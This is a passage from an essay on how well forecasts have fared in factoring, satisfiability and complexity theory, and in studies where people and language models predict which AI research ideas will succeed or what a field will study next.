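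- neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic
- neuromorphic AI, which runs on hardware modeled on nerve cells
- embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world or a realistic simulation
- multi-agent AI, in which specialised systems work together
- human-centered AI, designed from the start for work with people
- quantum AI

They say these futures are possible but not necessarily likely, and give no dates or probabilities. They required each direction to include a method as well as a goal, which should make it easier to tell whether a later advance came from the direction they named. But the categories are broad. Someone could already count Astra's notation as neuro-symbolic AI, or decide that a language model writing symbols is just a language model. A fair check in 2030 would need a rule for such cases, written in advance.

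## How did forecasts about factoring and satisfiability algorithms turn out?

It is easier to judge whether a forecast came true in classical computing than in AI, because a program either finds the factors of a number or doesn't, and mathematicians can sometimes prove or refute a hypothesis. Classical computing has two forecasting records long enough to be useful. Cryptographers have forecast progress in factoring by extending a trend, and complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem needs, have assigned probabilities to possible answers to open questions about satisfiability.

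### A steady rate for factoring

The security of RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. Longer keys are safer but slower, so a designer has to guess what attackers will be able to factor decades from now. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) turned this guess into a formula with explicit assumptions.

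*Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months and that attackers' budgets would double every ten years. It also assumed that better methods would halve, every 18 months, the computation needed to factor a given number, a gain of about 1.59× a year. This last assumption is purely a trend forecast. In his 1999 slides of the same title, Lenstra mentions a "continuous flow of new results" in factoring and assumes that current trends will persist.

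Most of those results were better ways to carry out one old idea. To factor n, look for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by n. For n = 91, 10² = 100 and 3² = 9 both leave 9. Then 91 divides 10² − 3² = (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), which gives the factors 7 and 13. For large n such pairs are rare, and the methods known as sieves find them by collecting many numbers with only small prime factors and combining those into squares. The best of them, the number field sieve, dates from around 1990. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to:

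L(n) = exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

Lenstra and Verheul measured work in MIPS-years, where one MIPS-year is a year's work by a computer that executes a million instructions per second. They took 5 × 10^5 MIPS-years as a safe level for 1982, because that was roughly the cost of breaking the US encryption standard of the time. For a later year y, the safe level is:

W(y) = 5 × 10^5 × 2^(2(y − 1982)/3) × 2^((y − 1982)/10)

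In 1999 a team had factored a 512-bit number with about 10^4 MIPS-years of work. A key of k bits is therefore long enough for year y if:

10^4 × L(2^k) / L(2^512) ≥ W(y) × 2^(2(y − 1999)/3)

The last factor in the formula allows for better algorithms. The formula gives 1,028 bits for 2002, 1,369 for 2010 and about 2,240 for 2026. Without that factor, it would give only about 1,530 bits for 2026, so nearly a third of the recommended length comes from assuming that algorithms would keep improving.

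### What the records show

Factoring methods improved much more slowly than Lenstra and Verheul's rate implied. In December 2009, a team factored a 768-bit number, RSA-768, with almost 2,000 core-years of work (one core-year is one processor core running for a year). In February 2020, another team factored the 829-bit RSA-250 with about 2,700 core-years. By the formula for L(n), RSA-250 should be about 6 times as hard as RSA-768, so it would have taken about 12,000 core-years with the methods and processors of 2009. Better methods and faster cores together therefore reduced the core-years needed by a factor of about 4.5, whereas Lenstra and Verheul's rate implies a factor of about 110 from methods alone over the same decade.

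If hardware and methods had both improved as assumed, the budget that factored a 512-bit number in 1999 would have been enough to factor one of about 1,150 bits by early 2020. Better hardware alone would have allowed about 790 bits. The actual record was 829 bits, although the teams that set the two records didn't spend equal amounts.

Progress slowed partly because no better general method followed the number field sieve, which was used to set both records. Lenstra and Verheul had extrapolated from about three decades in which new methods appeared repeatedly, and each could bring a large gain. For example, if we ignore terms that matter less for large numbers, the number field sieve needs about a quarter of the work of its predecessor, the quadratic sieve, at 512 bits and less than a three-thousandth at 1,024 bits. After 1999, researchers mostly made small gains by improving the sieve's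 software and settings.

The forecast was a poor prediction but still reasonable advice, because a key that is too short can expose everything it protects, while one that is too long only makes a computer slightly slower. Public factoring records also understate what a wealthy attacker could do. By the formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work as factoring RSA-250, or about 540,000 core-years. About half a million cores could do this in a year if the work can be divided well.

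### Sudden progress on a neighboring problem

Some other encryption systems depend on the discrete logarithm, the problem of finding the exponent x given g and g^x in a finite number system. If we keep only remainders after division by 7, for instance, 3^x = 6 has the solution x = 3. In 1984 Don Coppersmith found a method for systems with 2^n elements whose running time grew at roughly the same rate as that of the later number field sieve. For almost thirty years, nobody found a method whose running time grew substantially more slowly.

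In February 2013, Antoine Joux published a method whose running time grew more slowly with key length than that of earlier methods. By June, he and three colleagues had a method for number systems of small characteristic (those built from a small prime such as 2 or 3) whose running time rises only slightly faster than a power of the key length. The record for systems with 2^n elements went from 613 bits in 2005 to 6,168 bits in May 2013, though the record systems had a special structure that made them easier.

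A forecaster extrapolating from past trends in 2012 would have missed the breakthrough in discrete logarithms that followed. In 2014 Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel calculated that a system its designers had rated at 128 bits of security had only 59, so breaking it took 2^69 times less work than intended. At one halving every 18 months, a reduction of that size would take more than a century. The new methods didn't carry over to factoring or to the number systems based on large primes that many security products use, so even a forecaster who correctly predicted the breakthrough could have been wrong about which systems it would break.

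Lenstra's later chapter, *Key Lengths*, separates anticipated from unexpected cryptanalytic progress, and a steady rate can describe only the anticipated kind. The most recent surprise came in November 2026, when, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*, Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, found the two weaknesses within weeks. One lets an attacker bypass older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk. An attacker who shares work across many keys can reduce the computation per key even if a single key is as hard to factor as before. Lenstra and Verheul's formula treats one key at a time, so it doesn't account for that kind of gain. A designer who had followed their advice would have stopped using 1024-bit keys in about 2002.

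### The exponential time hypotheses

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses, each joining up to three variables or their negations with "or", and all the clauses must hold. For example, "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)" is true if a and c are both true. With n variables, there are 2^n assignments to try.

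A 3-SAT algorithm can easily do slightly better than trying all 2^n assignments of n variables. MIT complexity theorist Ryan Williams explains a simple way in Peterman's *MIT Complexity Theorist*. Exactly one of the eight ways to set the three variables in a clause makes the clause false, so the algorithm can try only the other seven and repeat the process. This takes about 7^(n/3), or 1.913^n, steps. Better methods had lowered this to about 1.31^n by the early 2020s.

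The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, would limit such improvements. If it is true, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero, so the number 1.31 could fall, but not all the way to 1. Under the strong version, SETH, which covers longer clauses, for every fixed b below 2 there is a clause length at which no algorithm can solve the problem in b^n steps. SETH implies ETH, and ETH implies P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve.

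Both hypotheses fell in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog he shares with William Gasarch, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, leaving out a much smaller factor, as:

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

The exponent is n multiplied by a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below cn for every fixed c > 0, but the quantity shrinks extremely slowly. If the constant hidden in the O were 1 and the logarithms were in base 2, the algorithm would beat 1.31^n only for formulas with more than about 2^550 variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Forecasting that such an algorithm exists is therefore very different from forecasting a useful gain, since even the largest theoretical surprise in the field for decades need not make any practical SAT program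 faster.

Fortnow also points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other hard problems, such as the traveling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. P versus NP remains open.

### Williams's odds and his reasons

Williams had published numerical odds on open problems in *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*. He gave P ≠ NP an 80 percent chance of being true, far less than most of his colleagues would. He says he first put it at about 75 percent and raised it after the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson objected. He gave the corresponding conjecture for exponential-time problems only a 45 percent chance.

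In *NP is Hard* (Computational Complexity, 2018), Fortnow replied that a 20 percent chance of P = NP was nearly 20 points too high. He thought arguments from past surprises singled out a few results and ignored the many theorems that turned out as expected. He also saw no comparable surprises since the early 1990s. This base-rate argument was reasonable, but the rate came from a period when only people were looking for proofs.

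Williams considered a different base rate. Researchers often find algorithms that are faster than anyone thought possible, whereas proofs that a problem is hard usually confirm what everybody believed. This difference is a reason to be less confident in hypotheses that no faster algorithm exists.

Williams had doubted SETH in particular since his student days. Other problems of comparable difficulty had algorithms that beat exhaustive search, and he saw no reason why general SAT should be an exception. For example, you can check whether some subset of n numbers adds up to a target by splitting the numbers into two halves, listing the subset sums of each half, and looking for a pair of sums that adds up to the target. This takes about 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2^n. In his slides *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, from about 2014, he called his belief that SETH is false the minority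 opinion.

Part of his reason was practical. He told Peterman that whether SETH was true was almost irrelevant to him, because trying to refute it gave him good ideas. The slides list several failures that paid off:

- In 2003 he tried to turn SAT into a search for triangles in a network. This failed because a connection between two points can encode too little, but it gave him a faster algorithm for Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network so that as many connections as possible cross the divide.
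- In 2010 he tried polynomials and the fast Fourier transform. They were no help with ordinary SAT, but they worked on certain circuits and led the next day to a proof that had eluded the field for years.
- In 2013 he tried fast matrix multiplication on a related problem about pairs of vectors, and ended up with a faster algorithm for finding shortest paths.

A direction can therefore be worth pursuing even if the forecast behind it is wrong. But an outsider could not infer from the usefulness of these results whether SETH would be refuted.

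### Scoring the settled questions

Williams's published odds limit how high his Brier scores could be. Since ETH implies P ≠ NP, he could not consistently have given ETH more than 80 percent, so his squared error on it was at most 0.8² = 0.64. He thought SETH was more likely false than true, so his error on it was below 0.25. Someone who had given each hypothesis 95 percent would score about 0.90 on both. Williams clearly did better on SETH than the majority, but this is a single success, and the two hypotheses aren't independent tests because the same algorithm refuted both.

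By contrast, the proof of L = BPL that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 supported the expected answer. L = BPL means that a computer with very little memory gains nothing from being able to make random choices. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that its truth "was never in serious doubt". A forecaster who gave a 95 percent probability that L = BPL is true would get a Brier score of 0.0025, where 0 is perfect.

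Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a text Gasarch wrote about two years earlier, in which he backed ETH and two similar hypotheses. One was that no algorithm for 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, takes substantially fewer than n² steps. The other was that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps. Anthropic's AI refuted both, with algorithms taking about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. Gasarch also counts the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate hard problems. OpenAI proved that conjecture, and Gasarch gives himself a score of one out of four. If he had given each prediction a 90 percent chance, his Brier score would have been (3 × 0.81 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.61, much worse than answering 50 percent every time.

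The time needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n^ω. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω is 2, but in November OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. A trend forecast would have done no better, since the best known upper bound on ω fell only from about 2.376 to 2.371 between 1990 and 2024.

| Claim | What specialists expected | Result in 2026 |
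|---|---|---|
| L = BPL | True | Proved |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Opinions divided | Proved |
| 3SUM needs about n² steps | True | Refuted |
| All shortest paths need about n³ steps | True | Refuted |
| ETH | True | Refuted |
| SETH | Mostly true, with Williams among the doubters | Refuted |
| ω = 2 | True, according to many | Refuted |

The table makes the experts look worse than they probably were. OpenAI released 372 results on October 6 alone, and people talk most about the famous and surprising ones. The refutations also vary in size. For a list of a billion numbers, cutting the number of steps from n² to n^1.9992 saves less than 2 percent, before counting any overhead. Gasarch suggests replacing the 3SUM hypothesis with a weaker one that sets the limit at n^1.5.

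A more serious selection problem is that hypotheses such as ETH are more likely to be settled, and to be settled first, if they are false. One algorithm is enough to refute ETH, but proving it would mean ruling out every possible algorithm and would also settle P versus NP. Suppose eight of ten such hypotheses are true, and only the two false ones get settled. A forecaster who gives all ten an 80 percent chance of being true is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16 over the whole set, but she scores 0.64 on the two that are settled. A reflexive skeptic who gives each 20 percent scores 0.04 on those two and would score 0.52 on all ten. This effect may explain some of Williams's advantage on SETH, and it could weaken as AI systems become able to prove that problems are hard, as OpenAI's did for matrix multiplication.

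### What did the long failure to refute ETH show?

Gasarch believed these hypotheses partly because many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. How much those failures should count depends on how likely the searches were to find a faster algorithm if one existed. Suppose a forecaster in 1999 gave ETH even odds, and thought that if a faster algorithm existed, researchers had a 2 percent chance of finding it each year. After 27 years without success, the chance that one exists falls only from 50 to about 37 percent. The yearly chance would have to be much higher for the failed searches to justify great confidence in ETH.

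He also acknowledged that the other evidence was thin. A fast algorithm for SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and he found this a more convincing reason to believe P ≠ NP than the failed attempts. For 3SUM, shortest paths and ETH, he knew of no theorem with such broad consequences, and wished there were one. A forecaster in 2024 could have used that admission to give these hypotheses less credence than P ≠ NP.

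### Had anyone named the route?

Researchers had proposed ways to refute SETH. Williams suggested one in *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture and Non-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds* (2024), based on the orthogonal vectors problem, which he had worked on earlier. Success would have refuted SETH but not necessarily ETH, which is a weaker claim and therefore harder to refute.

The bibliography of Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives some clues about the background to the proof. It includes several works on the complexity of tensors (multidimensional arrays of numbers) and others on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. One of the tensor papers, by Björklund and Kaski (2024), proved that a conjecture about tensors and a conjecture about the hardness of the set cover problem can't both be true. So researchers had already connected tensors with faster algorithms for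 very hard problems. But the citation doesn't show how the proof used that paper, and a connection between tensors and set cover doesn't provide a method for solving 3-SAT. Neither Fortnow's post nor Anthropic's statement on how the result arose credits anyone with proposing the method.

According to that statement, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input, after writing 14 million tokens. OpenAI's model independently reached a similar result. Nobody had refuted ETH in 27 years, and then two systems did so within days of each other. This suggests that the main change was in the ability to search, and that someone forecasting the date would have done better to follow AI's progress in mathematics than to study the literature on SAT.

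The idea also quickly became easier to understand. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. An elementary proof can still be hard to find, so its existence doesn't show that experts should have foreseen it.

### Judging what is true and judging when someone will show it

*The Second P =? NP Poll* reports that Gasarch wrote to more than 100 theorists in 2001 to ask about P versus NP, and exactly 100 replied. Of those, 61 thought P ≠ NP and 9 thought P = NP. The share who thought P ≠ NP was 83 percent in his second poll, in 2012, and 88 percent in his third, in 2019. The 2019 figures include no undecided respondents, so some of the rise may come from the way he counted.

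These poll percentages show how many respondents chose each answer, not how confident they were in it. If 88 of 100 people each think P ≠ NP is 60 percent likely, 88 percent will answer that it is true, but the group's average probability may be below 60 percent.

Aaronson had a firm opinion about whether P equals NP, but in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll* he declined to predict when a proof would come, because the date would depend almost entirely on new knowledge. He was unsure even of the order of magnitude: "decades, centuries, millennia, who knows?" Popper argued that the content of future discoveries is unpredictable, and Aaronson's reasoning applies the same idea to the date of a proof.

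Williams said on a slide that he believed SETH was false, and joked that he had no chance of being proved wrong in his lifetime because a proof of SETH would be so hard to find. The joke was sensible about the difficulty of a proof, but with that remark he didn't predict when SETH might be refuted.

The probability that a conjecture will be refuted by a given date is the probability that it is false multiplied by the probability that someone refutes it by then if it is. If a forecaster in 2018 gave SETH a 75 percent chance of being false, and gave researchers a 10 percent chance of refuting it by the end of 2026 if it was, her forecast of a refutation by then was 0.75 × 0.10, or 7.5 percent. If a refutation appeared in time, her squared error would be 0.06 on whether SETH was true and 0.86 on whether anyone would refute it by the deadline. For L = BPL, a forecaster could have been almost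 certain of the answer for decades without having a good way to estimate the year of the proof.

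## Can anyone tell in advance which research ideas will work?

The quality of a direction forecast is limited by how well the forecaster can judge ideas that nobody has carried out. Complexity theorists have settled too few open questions for anyone to measure that ability in their field, but several groups have recently measured it in AI research, some with thousands of ideas at a time. Some groups asked people or language models which of two ideas would work better, and others asked what a field would study next.

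### Choosing the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) gave forecasters descriptions of a research goal and two competing methods, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. Forecasters had to predict which method would win on more of the benchmarks for that goal. The methods and results came from AI conference papers. Wen and colleagues paired only methods compared in the same paper, so that differences between experiments would not decide the winner. They tested forecasters on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after June 1, 2024, when the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ended.

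They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and gave it a program that finds and summarises earlier papers. For comparison, they recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics in language processing, who judged 45 of the test pairs and spent about nine minutes on each.

| Test | Forecaster | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,585 published pairs | GPT-4.1 with paper search, before fine-tuning | 51.9% |
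| | The same system after fine-tuning | 77% |
| 45 published pairs in language processing | Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% |
| | Best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| | Fine-tuned system | 64.4% |
| 33 pairs with an unpublished idea | Fine-tuned system | 63.6% |

Flipping a coin for each pair would score 50 percent. The test was slightly stricter for the models than for the experts, because a model's answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places.

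The 77 percent accuracy is solid evidence that past results help predict future ones. The comparison with experts is much weaker. It covers only 45 pairs, of which the system got 29 right and the experts' majority vote got 22, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 50 to 77 percent. The figure for the best experts overstates their accuracy, because Wen and colleagues chose them by their scores on the same pairs.

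The experts also hardly agreed with one another. Each sided with the majority of their group 75 percent of the time, but five people flipping coins would match theirs about 69 percent of the time, since each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The majority vote therefore reflected little shared knowledge. A specialist who spent a week on a pair might do better than these researchers did in nine minutes.

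The test on unpublished ideas is the closest to a real forecast, because no model could have had access to the results. Researchers had tried these ideas for a separate project, and each pair compared a new idea with an existing method. The system was right on 21 of the 33 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but could be luck.

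Wen and colleagues also checked whether the system relied on superficial cues. When they added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, its accuracy barely changed. It did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won, though it slightly favored longer descriptions. A language model proposed hundreds of other possible cues, such as a preference for advanced mathematics, of which 289 were usable. For 255 of these, the system's accuracy stayed above a threshold of 62 percent on the pairs where the cue pointed to the wrong idea.

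The system's accuracy averaged 68.5 percent when a cue pointed to the wrong answer and 81.3 percent when it pointed to the right one, so the system seems to use such cues somewhat without depending on them. Wen and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it relies on some other irrelevant feature. The system also gives no reasons for its predictions, so a forecaster cannot check whether its grounds still apply to an unfamiliar kind of idea. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy fell to 48 percent.

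### A smaller model and a wider test

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tried a similar task with Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on one graphics processor. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks and kept 869 for testing. Qwen3-8B got 77.1 percent right after fine-tuning, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. As in the earlier experiment, a model had to answer correctly with the pair shown in both orders, so one that guessed at random each time would score about 25 percent.

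This is less of a forecast than the earlier experiment, because Mule and colleagues drew the training and test ideas from the same years, so the model could learn which kinds of method were winning at the time. They also tried 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, with results from 2024 or later. The best version of the small model got 49 percent right, and GPT-5 got 46 percent. Each pair was shown in both orders, and a model had to choose correctly both times to get credit. Guessing separately each time would score about 25 percent, but guessing once per pair and keeping that answer would score about 50 percent, which is as good as either model. The scoring may hide some skill, because a model that changes its answer gets no credit.

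The skill carries over to some extent. One version of the small model scored 67.5 percent on the test pairs that Wen and colleagues built. However, its written explanations became superficial during training. It sometimes chose an idea for being "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

### Ratings before and after the work

Researchers and funders usually judge ideas by discussing their merits, without experimental results. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how reliable such judgments are in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They assigned each of 43 researchers a random idea from the researcher's preferred topics. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then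 rated the papers, and Si and colleagues compared these ratings with those the ideas had received before the experiments.

| Average rating (1 to 10) | Idea only | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, reviewers clearly preferred the AI ideas. Afterwards, the human ideas scored higher, although with so few projects that difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas' ratings fell more than the human ideas' ratings, and this difference is statistically significant.

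The ratings of individual ideas matter more for forecasting than these averages. A correlation of 1 between early and later ratings would mean that the early ratings predicted the later ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that they carried no information. Reviewers predicted the average effectiveness of the human ideas almost exactly, but the correlation across individual human ideas was 0.02, so they could not tell which ones would work. Among AI ideas, the correlation was 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement, so the ideas that reviewers first found most exciting tended to get lower excitement ratings later.

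These correlations are imprecise. With about 20 ideas in each group, a moderate relationship could go undetected, and disagreement among reviewers would make it even harder to detect. All the ideas also concerned ways of prompting language models, which take few resources to test. An idea with a mathematical argument behind it might be easier to judge.

The written reviews suggest one reason for the poor predictions. Many reviewers who saw only the ideas rated them as if the experiments would succeed. One wrote that the outcome was hard to predict and that a successful version would be worth publishing. Such a rating estimates an idea's value if it works, but a forecaster also needs to estimate how likely it is to work. Once there were results, reviewers noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that barely beat a simple alternative.

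### Whether, how and when

An idea can be better than its rival and still never lead to the advance a forecaster has in mind. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models, the newest of which was GPT-5.4, separate questions about whether, how and when an advance would happen. They based the questions on 4,760 advances from eight fields of science, published between January 2024 and March 2026.

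To test the first of these, they mixed real findings with altered versions and asked whether each would be shown by a given date. The models were right 45 to 53 percent of the time, less than the 57 percent they would have scored by always answering "no". The models did much better at predicting how an advance would come about. GPT-5.4 picked the right approach out of four in 79 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for guessing. But the models could tell from the question that one of the four would succeed, and whether any approach will succeed is often what someone forecasting research directions most needs to know.

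The models also gave dates that were too late, with median errors ranging from 4 to 26 months. Wu and colleagues treat this as a bias in the models, but much of it could come from the choice of questions. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an advance is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years, so her median date is five years away. If the test includes only advances that came within two years, she will appear to be about four years late on average.

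In a smaller comparison, people predicted whether 100 advances in AI would happen more accurately than GPT-4o did. Given the same background material, people were right 73 percent of the time and GPT-4o was right 52.5 percent of the time. The experts who did no better than chance had a different task, judging pairs of methods, while the participants here answered after many of the advances had been published. They were told to skip any they recognised, but that would not remove ones they half remembered. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, so the result is weak evidence of how people compare with the best current models.

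### Predicting what a field will study

It is easier to predict which topics researchers will take up. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, turned 143,000 AI papers into a network of 64,719 concepts, linking two concepts when a title or abstract mentioned both. Their benchmark, Science4Cast, gives a method the network as it stood one, three or five years before 2021, and the method ranks 10 million unlinked pairs by how likely they are to become linked. According to ChemistryViews, the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

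They scored each ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair that later became linked ranks above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best methods reached 0.93 at predicting which pairs would appear together in at least one later paper, and more than 0.995 for at least three papers.

These scores are impressive, but many of the links are uninformative about research. The ten most connected concepts in the network include "real world", "experimental result" and "large scale", so a method can raise its score by predicting that common phrases will keep appearing alongside new ones. The strongest methods relied on measures such as how many links a concept already had, which is close to predicting that popular topics will stay popular.

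*Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) predicted which new pairs of concepts would attract many citations. Its best network reached an AUC of 0.948 on data from 2019. Citations are a better measure of importance than two concepts appearing in the same abstract, but they measure attention, and a paper can attract a lot of attention without improving any method.

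Forecasting the content of a paper is much harder. In *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), models read the earlier papers on which a future AI paper would build most heavily, then wrote the title and abstract they expected. Another model scored the similarity to the real abstract from 1 to 10. Submitting one of the earlier papers scored 4.31, and a paraphrase of the real abstract scored 10. The best system, a GPT-5 agent that could search the older literature, scored 5.86, about 27 percent of the way from repeating old work to describing the new paper. It was also given the key earlier papers, which a real forecaster could not identify in advance.

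Ajith and colleagues also used trends to forecast how much each of 202 topics' share of all papers would rise or fall over a year. Extending a straight line explained about 15 percent of the variation between topics, and the best method explained 17 percent. These simple methods mostly failed to predict even changes in the popularity of whole topics, which requires no judgment of individual ideas.

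They also had models generate a year of imaginary papers, each able to build on the earlier ones. These papers were less varied than real research and became less novel as the year went on. A forecaster who asks a model for a list of untapped directions may therefore get many versions of the same few ideas, which are likely to fail together.

### When a vague idea counts as a success

In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write proposals that resemble later work. Each model received a research question and up to five papers from before the cutoff. A second model compared each proposal with conference papers from 2025 and recorded the closest match. On 819 test questions, training raised the largest model's score from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100.

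Much of that score comes from the question. Before training, the same model scored 62.6 when given the question without any of the papers. Wang and colleagues had derived each question from a later paper, so the model did not have to choose a question that would turn out to be fruitful, which is a large part of forecasting a research direction.

Wang and colleagues also had an AI coding agent carry out two high-scoring proposals. One, a way of choosing between reasoning strategies, raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by about 4 percent, and the other improved a method for merging models. Such proposals can therefore work, but two selected examples cannot show how often. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score favors mainstream and incremental work, and an original idea that nobody pursued would score badly however good it was.

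In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), models also had to choose the questions. The benchmark, IdeaForecastBench, covers 52 machine learning topics at 12 monthly cutoffs, for a total of 624 cases. In each case, a model reads earlier papers on the topic and proposes five ideas. The model scores a hit if another model judges that at least one idea matches a paper from roughly the next three months.

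Given a short summary of recent papers, GPT-4.1 produced at least one idea that matched a later paper in 76 percent of cases, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B did so in 95 percent. These rates are high partly because each model had five attempts and an average of 313 later papers to match. The share of individual ideas that matched a paper was lower, at 30 percent for GPT-4.1 and 55 percent for Qwen2.5-14B.

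The smaller model may also lead because its ideas are vaguer. A prediction like "someone will make reasoning more efficient" is almost certain to come true, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to work on. Li and colleagues had a model rate how broad each idea was without seeing any later papers. The broadest ideas matched a later paper 41 percent of the time and the most specific ones 21 percent, and Qwen2.5's ideas were consistently broader than GPT-4.1's. Most of the lead remained under a stricter matching rule, but a broad idea can pass that rule too, so Li and colleagues could not say how much of the lead was due to breadth.

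Judging whether a paper matches a forecast is itself difficult. One forecast was for an automated search for jailbreaks that plans its tactics. The judge accepted a paper that used seven predefined attacks and rejected another whose system discovered its own attacks. In an earlier version of the study, eight human judges agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

Even a precise, correct forecast of this kind predicts what researchers will publish, which can differ from what will work. A 2016 forecast of more papers adding attention to recurrent networks, such as Olah and Carter's, would have scored well for a while but missed the Transformer.

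### From small improvements to breakthroughs

The experiments on pairs measure which ideas work, but most of the pairs come from ordinary research, in which one method beats another on an established benchmark. A breakthrough might be easier to recognise, because its effect is larger. The small model that Mule and colleagues trained was right on 71 percent of pairs with close results and about 85 percent of pairs with wider gaps. On the pairs with the widest gaps, however, most of their trained models leaned strongly towards the newer idea. Newer methods do tend to win, but knowing this doesn't help a forecaster choose between candidates that are all new.

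Published results are also a selected sample, because researchers seldom write up ideas that failed completely. A system's training data therefore includes few such failures if it comes from papers, while someone sorting through raw ideas would encounter many. This may partly explain why accuracy was lower on the unpublished ideas, though 33 pairs are too few to be sure of the difference.

A benchmark result also shows only which method won at the scale of that experiment. For a scale-dependent innovation such as the Transformer, a system could correctly predict the winner of a small test without predicting how much it would matter later. Because these systems learn from past winners, they may undervalue an idea that wins for a new reason. For example, a system trained on translation results up to 2016 might well have underrated a design without recurrence.

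Suppose, generously, that none of this matters and a judge is right 77 percent of the time about single ideas, both those that are breakthroughs and those that are not. Suppose also that one idea in 100 is a breakthrough. Out of 10,000 ideas, the judge sorts them as follows:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs | 77 | 23 | 100 |
| Other ideas | 2,277 | 7,623 | 9,900 |
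| Total | 2,354 | 7,646 | 10,000 |

Only about 3 percent of the ideas the judge approves are breakthroughs (77 of 2,354). The judge approves a minority of ordinary ideas, but there are so many ordinary ideas that these mistakes far outnumber the breakthroughs it finds. For half of the approved ideas to be breakthroughs, it would have to reject more than 99 percent of the ordinary ones.

Such a judge could still save a lot of work. Researchers would try about 31 ideas for each breakthrough, instead of an average of 100 without the judge. If each trial takes 100 hours, roughly what researchers spent in the execution experiment, the time per breakthrough falls from 10,000 hours to about 3,100. However, the judge would reject 23 of the 100 breakthroughs, so they would never be tried. With a judge who is right 64 percent of the time, close to the result on unpublished ideas, researchers would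 need about 57 trials for each breakthrough.

Adding a second judge with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise the share of breakthroughs to about 10 percent among the ideas that both approved. But two models trained on the same papers would probably share many mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

In a direction forecast, screening raises the chance that the list contains a breakthrough by much more than it raises the chance that any one entry is a breakthrough. If the ideas succeed or fail independently, a list of 30 unscreened ideas has a 26 percent chance of containing at least one breakthrough (1 − 0.99^30). If the 77 percent judge has approved all 30 ideas, that chance is 63 percent, though each idea still has only about a 3 percent chance of being a breakthrough.

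## Which approach has done better in tournaments and in older technology forecasts?

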